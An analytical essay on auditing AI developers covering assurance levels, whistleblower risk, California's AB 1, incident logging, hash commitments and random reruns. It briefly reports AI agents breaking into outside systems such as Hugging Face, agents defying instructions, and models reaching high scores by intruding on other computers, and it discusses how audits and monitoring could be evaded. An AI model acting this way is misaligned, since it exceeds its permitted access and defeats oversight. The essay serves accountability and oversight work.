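Random rechecks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Suppose an auditor examines 40 evaluations, and a second group reruns eight chosen at random. If the auditor reported four of the 40 falsely, the second group has a 61% chance of rerunning at least one of them. With a single false result the chance is only 20%, but an auditor who hopes to stay in business for years would take that risk at every audit.

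Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI developers than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of plants. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and only a few organisations can test them. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. Honest audits might have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

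### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. It proposes that auditors verify a company's safety claims and examine its practices, including how it uses its own models in-house. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

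| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor may see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
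| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; continuous monitoring; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

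AAL-1 resembles the limited assurance that companies buy for sustainability reports. At this level, the auditor would probably have to accept the invented developer's explanation for testing only four categories. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and read some of the logs. Brundage and colleagues think this would catch a company that had published only its favourable results. The auditor would also check that the model it examined was the one customers were using. Abraham and Bucknall found that the public cannot check this for any of nine major developers.

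Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the proposal came out. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

An auditor with this much access might still see a misleading selection of models. A company may run dozens, including in-house versions with fewer safeguards than the public one, and an auditor who examines only the flagship could reach a conclusion that is true of it but not of the others. To look for undisclosed training runs, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, or checking that the known projects account for all the computing power the company used. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

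The weakest part of the proposal concerns money. At AAL-1, auditors would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they could not depend too heavily on one client, and people would have to wait before moving between auditor and developer. Only at AAL-3 must the fee come from someone other than the audited company. The Gujarat results suggest starting much earlier. A central pool needs no new technology, and an AAL-1 auditor, who has to rely on the company's word and on personal judgement, has the most room to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other ways of paying. (Several of them work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.)

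Even an AAL-4 auditor could confirm only that a company ran its tests and reported them honestly, which would not address Cotra's objection that the tests themselves may be poor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All four levels depend partly on what staff tell the auditor. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how risky those conversations can be for staff.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI had concluded that the three handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depends on.

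The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the account they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

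OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It repeated that an investigation had found clear policy violations, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the policy allowed and what the three sent to whom. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. The researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Whoever is right, an employee who has seen a colleague lose his job, and heard him say it was over contact with an evaluator, may well say less in the next interview.

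A written agreement would reduce this risk. Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor could list what staff may discuss and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The developer would promise not to punish anyone who stays within the list, but could still discipline an employee who leaked model weights.

### OpenAI invites evaluators in

OpenAI had already begun to give outsiders more access to its work. On 22 September it said that they could assess its models during training and internal testing as well as before release, and that it might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work. *OpenAI新举措*, an article by 杨 in the Chinese financial press, also reports that Anthropic had announced a week earlier that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would test its models.

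OpenAI also published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to defend for a wrong figure in a system card, because readers keep relying on it in the meantime. The published audit could also end up describing only the repaired system, so an auditor should report both the original finding and the fix, with dates for each.

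In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

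The pilot is still a clear improvement over testing a finished model through an API for a few weeks. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI could narrow or end it.

### California's AB 1

AB 1, introduced in California by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on 7 December 2026, would require embedded evaluators by law. It would revise SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators "and actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the threshold for covered models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ training calculations and count AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Justice, which would have to enforce the law, is a formal co-sponsor.

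The evaluators' independence will matter more than whether they work on site. If a developer can choose its evaluator, set the fee and end the contract, the law will recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. A stronger version would have the state assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to recheck some of their work. It would also bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently assessed.

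Rules like these probably won't protect the largest companies from competition, as long as the serious restrictions fall only on frontier developers. Mowshowitz expects some people to object that the bill does protect them, and he replies that its restrictions put frontier developers at a disadvantage. But the lower threshold will bring in more models, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs more than $1 million, which would burden a small company far more than one with billions in revenue.

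A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues count increasing the supply without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. If a law suddenly requires more audits than competent people can do, some developers will get cheap, inadequate audits like the 24,000-rupee pollution audit. Starting with the few largest developers would allow time to train more auditors.

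Companies may also worry that embedded evaluators will leak trade secrets or details useful to attackers. Secure workrooms and penalties for leaks would address much of that concern, and financial auditors already see confidential records on similar terms. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it, so the final rules may differ.

### What stored records are for

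An embedded evaluator can watch this year's tests but needs records to learn what happened last year. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search transcripts of its own past tests, and it found earlier cases of its models reaching real systems. Anthropic could not have found these cases if it had kept only the scores, because a score shows whether the model solved the task, and a model that broke into somebody else's computer to find the answer may score very well.

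The Decoder reported that after the attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had documented dozens of other incidents in which agents defied their instructions, across all the major AI companies.

To be useful years later, a stored test run should include every command the model gave, every outside address it contacted, the instructions it received, a snapshot of the model and any alarms from the monitoring software. The company should also keep a hash of each file with someone outside the company, so that an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

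An auditor who reads a random sample of these records will probably miss a rare incident. If four of 100,000 test runs involved a break-in, an auditor who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the four. Searching all 100,000 runs for connections to addresses outside the test network would be much more effective and could be mostly automated. AAL-2 auditors get only samples of the logs, so the company would have to run this search for them, preferably with software the auditors supply.

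### Why a rising count can be good news

A company that starts searching properly for incidents will probably report more of them, just as American companies corrected more of their emissions figures once they looked harder. Readers may conclude that the company's models have become more dangerous, when it has only become better at finding incidents it used to miss.

To interpret a count of incidents, readers need a denominator, the number of times an incident could have happened and someone would have noticed it. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 tests each year in which its model could reach outside systems. The developer searches the records of a random 5,000 tests in year one and all of them in year two.

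| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the model could reach outside systems | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tests searched | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents found | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per 10,000 tests searched | 4 | 2 |

The count rises fivefold, but the rate per test searched halves. Dividing by the number of tests run instead would give 0.4 per 10,000 in year one and 2 per 10,000 in year two, which would make the model look worse even though the increase came from a better search.

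The halved rate doesn't prove improvement either. With only two incidents in year one, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per 10,000. If the developer kept its records, it can check whether the rate fell by searching the other 45,000 tests from year one. If it finds eight more incidents, the total is ten in each year and the rate hasn't changed. The report should then list those eight under the year they happened and note that the developer found them a year later.

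The number of incidents found depends on the quality of the search as well as its size. To measure that quality, a developer could have an outsider plant 50 fake incidents in the records without telling the staff who search them. If the staff find 20 fakes in year one and 40 in year two, the search has become twice as sensitive, so the number of real incidents found could double even if no more occurred. The fakes need to resemble real incidents, including the ones that are hard to spot, or the search will seem better than it is.

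Tests also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to misbehave. A 40-hour test offers far more chances than a ten-minute one, so a report should give the total hours too, and separate tests with internet access from those without. It should use a fixed definition of an incident and count attempts that the safeguards stopped separately from attempts that succeeded.

Reporting deadlines serve a different purpose. OpenAI set its own deadlines for reporting misalignment in September 2026. Deadlines that run from the discovery of an incident, like SB 53's, prevent a company from delaying reports of incidents it knows about. But a company that never searches its records won't discover any incidents, so it will never miss a deadline.

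## What the cases share, and a yearly report built on it

Every check in the earlier sections compared a report with something else, such as a dated plan, an older report or a measurement. The table shows what each comparison exposed and what happened as a result. A "hidden change" is a change of method, category or commitment that readers cannot notice from the report.

| Report | Compared with | What this exposed | What it missed | Who compared them | What followed |
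|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial papers | Plans registered before the trial | Hidden changes, omissions | Wrong data | Academics | 58 letters, one correction |
| Medical and animal papers | Reporting checklists | Omissions | False statements | Researchers and editors | Fuller papers where editors pressed for answers |
| Toxic releases | Plants' filings under other laws | Omissions, wrong figures | Errors repeated in both filings | Regulator | About 1,000 corrections or late reports |
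| HFC-23 emissions | Gas in the air | Inflated claims | Which plants were responsible | Atmospheric scientists | A request for voluntary explanations |
| Companies' 2020 climate targets | Their own earlier reports | Omissions | Wrong emissions figures | Academics | No clear effect on share prices |
| AI transparency answers | A list of 100 indicators | Omissions | False answers | Academics | Better answers before the final scores |
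| AI safety frameworks | Saved earlier versions | Hidden changes | Broken promises | One researcher | A proposed duty to list every change |
| o3's FrontierMath score | A later run by the test's creator | A possible inflated claim | Whether the model or the settings explained the gap | Epoch AI | An argument over versions and settings |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | OpenAI's safety framework | A possible inflated claim of compliance | Whether the model had the disputed ability | A watchdog | No known ruling |
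| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Surprise repeat measurements | Inflated claims | Pollution on other days | Independent engineers | More honest audits and less pollution, under a wider reform |

None of these comparisons caught all three faults. Comparing a report with plans and older reports exposed hidden changes and omissions but could not show whether a figure was true. Comparing it with measurements could show that a figure was wrong, but often not why. A yearly AI safety report therefore has to allow both kinds of comparison.

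What happened after each comparison seems to have depended largely on who made it. The US Environmental Protection Agency can demand an answer from a plant, and many plants corrected their filings. Goldacre's team could only write to journals. The cases also differ in that a wrong number on a form is easier to admit than a switched outcome in a published paper. But authors also supplied most of the missing details when asked by an editor who would decide whether to publish. So someone with that kind of power over AI developers needs to read their reports.

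### What is different about AI

Outsiders can't measure AI safety as independently as they can measure air quality, because they usually have to test a model through the developer's API and under its terms of use. The developer can therefore shut them out. *Silent Updates* describes how Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer.

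AI tests also become less useful over time. In twenty years, counting deaths will still be a good way to judge a heart drug, but developers may have to retire a safety test within a year. If a developer replaces a random half of its tests every year, only a quarter of the originals are left after two years. The developer therefore needs to introduce each new test while the old one still catches some failures, or the overlap method won't work.

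A factory can publish how much lead it released without helping anyone cause harm, but some details of how an AI model was tested for its ability to help build weapons would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues, who designed the STREAM template, recommend that developers leave these details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

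Finally, few companies report. A regulator that oversees thousands of factories can notice when one factory's figures look odd beside the others'. Only twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, and they often run different tests. The small number also makes it harder to protect a company that admits a problem. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some of the information they share with one another, but acknowledge that readers may guess the company from the tests it ran. But with only twelve reports, auditors can read each one closely.

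### A model report

Suppose the invented developer planned to test all five categories in year two but stopped partway through the fifth, where its model had done worst. A report with seven fields could look like this.

| Field | Entry for year two | Fault it exposes | Case it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests planned | Listed in last year's report: 400 requests, 80 in each of five categories | Omission | Clinical trial registries |
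| Tests run | Four categories finished; fifth stopped on 9 May after 30 requests, because of doubts about the wording | Omission | Trials with no posted results |
| Counts by category | 1, 0, 2 and 1 of 80; fifth category 3 of 30 (last year 8 of 80) | Hidden change | Toxic release filings, with a figure for each chemical |
| Snapshot | All results from the version released on 2 June, with its permanent identifier | Inflated claim | AI system cards |
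| Method changes | New grading program from next year; on this year's 350 answers the old one counts 7 harmful and the new one 11 | Hidden change | Greenhouse gas inventories |
| Last year's claims | "We test five categories before each release": changed to four (weaker) | Hidden change, omission | Vanished climate targets; AI safety frameworks |
| Refuting finding | Claim: at most 4 of 80 in each finished category. Wrong if a rerun on this snapshot finds 5 or more | Inflated claim | The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute |

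A reader of this report would know that the fifth category was unfinished and that the model's early results in it were no better than last year's. Thirty requests are too few for a reliable rate, but the results still give the reader a reason to ask about them.

**Tests planned.** A developer can publish next year's test plan in this year's report, which makes it much harder to run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. Reuel and colleagues ask for a public, dated plan, with rules for choosing and excluding tasks, before anyone has finished building the test. The plan should also specify which models it covers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* registered a rule that admitted only mid-tier conversational models from four named companies. A developer could write "every model we release to customers after 1 March, and every model more than 100 of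 our staff use".

**Tests run.** This field has to include abandoned tests and repeated attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests on average, it has about a 9% chance of complying with one or none in a single run of 80 requests. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run looks that good is about 59%. A reader who sees only "1 of 80" cannot tell whether the developer ran the test once or ten times.

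**Snapshot.** If the developer tested several versions, each result needs its own snapshot identifier. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the model file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how such a commitment can stop a developer from passing an audit with one model and serving customers another, if a further cryptographic proof ties each answer to the committed model. The developer should commit to the model before seeing the auditor's questions, because otherwise it could train a model to pass them.

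**Method changes.** In the example, the new grading program counts 11 harmful answers where the old one counts 7. If next year's report shows a similar rise, readers will know that the new program alone could explain it.

**Last year's claims.** The developer should copy every claim from last year's report and mark it kept, changed or withdrawn. Removed commitments are especially easy to miss. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu found that developers did not clearly announce 23 of 31 removals in their explanations. A legal duty to give reasons may not fix this. Developers did not clearly announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions finished before California's law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to predict how their models will perform in the near future, and the next report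 could mark those predictions too.

**Refuting finding.** A developer could choose a finding that would never occur, such as a model complying with half of all harmful requests. One way to check for this is to apply the same wording to older models. If none of them would have failed, the claim is probably too easy. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) addresses a similar problem with software that predicts which research topics will grow. On past data, 85 of the software's 120 picks grew fast. About 2 would have done so if picked at random from all the topics, and about 27 if picked at random from the software's own shortlist, which is a much fairer comparison. Gracia also wrote down in advance what it would mean if future picks did no better than chance, and promised to publish that result.

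Exploratory findings need their own section, which could also record disagreements among staff about what the results mean.

### Sealing a plan or a result

The developer can publish a hash of its 400 harmful requests instead of their wording. Kalzumeus, a website that explains the technique plainly, gives the hash of the sentence "This is what a hash looks like.", which begins 9ca61274. Without the full stop, the hash begins 19e38c49. If the hashing method is sound, there is no known practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

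An auditor who receives the file a year later calculates its hash again. If the result matches the original, the list is identical to the one the developer had on the day it published the hash.

Before hashing a file of withheld results, the developer also adds a long random string to it, and reveals the string when it discloses the file. Without the string, anyone could hash all 81 possible counts out of 80 requests and see which one matched.

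Anthropic already does something like this with security flaws that its models find in other people's software. It cannot describe a flaw in public until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it, so it first publishes a hash. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, but marks entries that are withdrawn or duplicates. In November it explained that three of its totals had fallen since October, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of others. Outsiders can check entries once they are made public. The security firm VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

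A matching hash does not prove that the contents are true. If the developer's staff write "2 of 80" when the count was 8, the hash will still match. Gracia makes the same point about sealed predictions, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes it about the records of AI agents. The date also needs outside confirmation. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Gracia avoided this by using a service that anchors the date in the public record of Bitcoin transactions.

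One matching file also doesn't prove that the developer had no others. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) prepared twelve files that each named a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election but all had the same hash. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, they published that hash and announced that they had correctly predicted the result a year early. They did this to show that MD5, the hashing method they used, was no longer safe.

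A better method prevents that trick, but the developer could still use a simpler one. It could seal one plan with five categories and another with four, publish both hashes, and later open only the plan that suits it. To prevent this, the developer should have to use a register that accepts only one file under each agreed name, such as "test plan, year two". If the developer needs to replace the plan, the old entry should stay visible, marked as withdrawn, and the auditor should open both plans.

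### How many results to rerun

A plan and a hash leave the numbers themselves unchecked, so an auditor has to test some of them again. Suppose, as in the earlier example about rechecking an auditor's work, that four of 40 results are false. An auditor who picks eight at random leaves 32 alone. The first false result is among those 32 with probability 32/40. If it is, the second escapes with probability 31/39, and so on. The chance that all four escape is

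(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) = 0.39

so the auditor has a 61% chance of picking at least one false result. With 16 reruns the chance rises to 88%.

| False results among the 40 | Chance of picking at least one with 8 reruns | With 16 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% |
| 4 | 61% | 88% |
| 8 | 86% | 99% |

Random reruns are therefore good at catching widespread falsehood but often miss a single lie. The chance of catching a developer that keeps publishing false results grows over the years. Even with eight reruns a year, a developer that publishes four false results every year has about a 94% chance of being caught within three years.

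These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false result, which is optimistic. A model's answers vary, so a rerun can give a different count even if the original was honest. Suppose the developer counted 8 failures out of 80 and published 4. If the model's true failure rate is 10%, a rerun will show four or fewer failures about 9% of the time, which would seem to confirm the false figure. If reruns expose only half of the false results they cover, the chance of catching the developer falls from 61% to 35% with eight reruns, and from 88% to 60% with 16.

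Regrading the stored answers avoids the chance variation, because the answers stay the same. But an auditor cannot tell from regrading whether the developer stored all its answers, or whether they came from the right model, so the auditor should regrade some results and rerun others.

The results also have to be chosen at random, in a way that both sides can verify. A developer that chooses them itself will avoid the false ones, and if the auditor chooses in private, the public has to trust the auditor. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method in which the company first registers hashes of all its items with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that no single party controls issues a random number, which determines the sample. If the company refuses to open a chosen item, that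 item counts as failed.

The register's rule of one file per name also matters here. Without it, the developer could secretly seal five versions of its 40 results, each with a different random sample, and show the auditor only the luckiest one. The chance of catching the developer with eight reruns would then drop from 61% to about 8%. No sample can expose a test that the developer left off the list, so the report also needs a plan.

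### Four objections

The first objection is cost. Sealing is almost free, since Karamuk and colleagues' software committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. Running two grading programs on 350 answers is also cheap. But if all 40 tests cost the same, rerunning eight adds a fifth to the testing bill and rerunning 16 adds two-fifths. The auditor's time will probably cost even more, which is another reason to start with the largest developers. Smaller ones could fill in the same fields without compulsory reruns.

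Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A fixed list of dangers would help, because a developer that did not test for a listed danger would have to write "not tested". Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting legal liability for what companies disclose, and giving other developers' safety information only to companies that share their own. They also propose that each company pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as it reports in good faith.

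Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because most of the fields reveal little that a rival could use. A count of harmful answers, for example, does not show how the developer trained its model. The developer can seal sensitive plans and results, and outsiders can still score some secret tests. *Hashmarks* (2023) describes a method for tests with dangerous answers, in which testers publish hashes of the correct answers and compare them with hashes of the model's answers. The paper acknowledges that this is still an imperfect balance between checking for dangerous knowledge and keeping it from spreading.

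A more serious worry is that developers will choose tests because they are easy to repeat. An auditor can rerun a list of 80 questions in minutes, but a month-long trial in which people try to plan an attack with the model's help may reveal far more about the danger. To keep such trials in the report, the auditor could draw part of the random sample from them and recount their results from recordings and logs instead of repeating them. Readers should also check how the mix of tests changes from year to year. If a developer ran ten trials with people last year and plans two for next year, it should explain why.

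Developers will also adapt to the form. They may train their models on the kinds of request that appear in it every year, or fill each field with something correct but useless. Rotating or secret tests make such training harder, though Abraham and Bucknall expect that they will not stop it altogether. To discourage useless answers, the auditor could pick a few entries each year and ask the staff who ran those tests to explain them in person. If an entry mentioned "doubts about the wording", for instance, the auditor could ask which of the 80 requests the staff doubted and whether they had used the same wording the year before.
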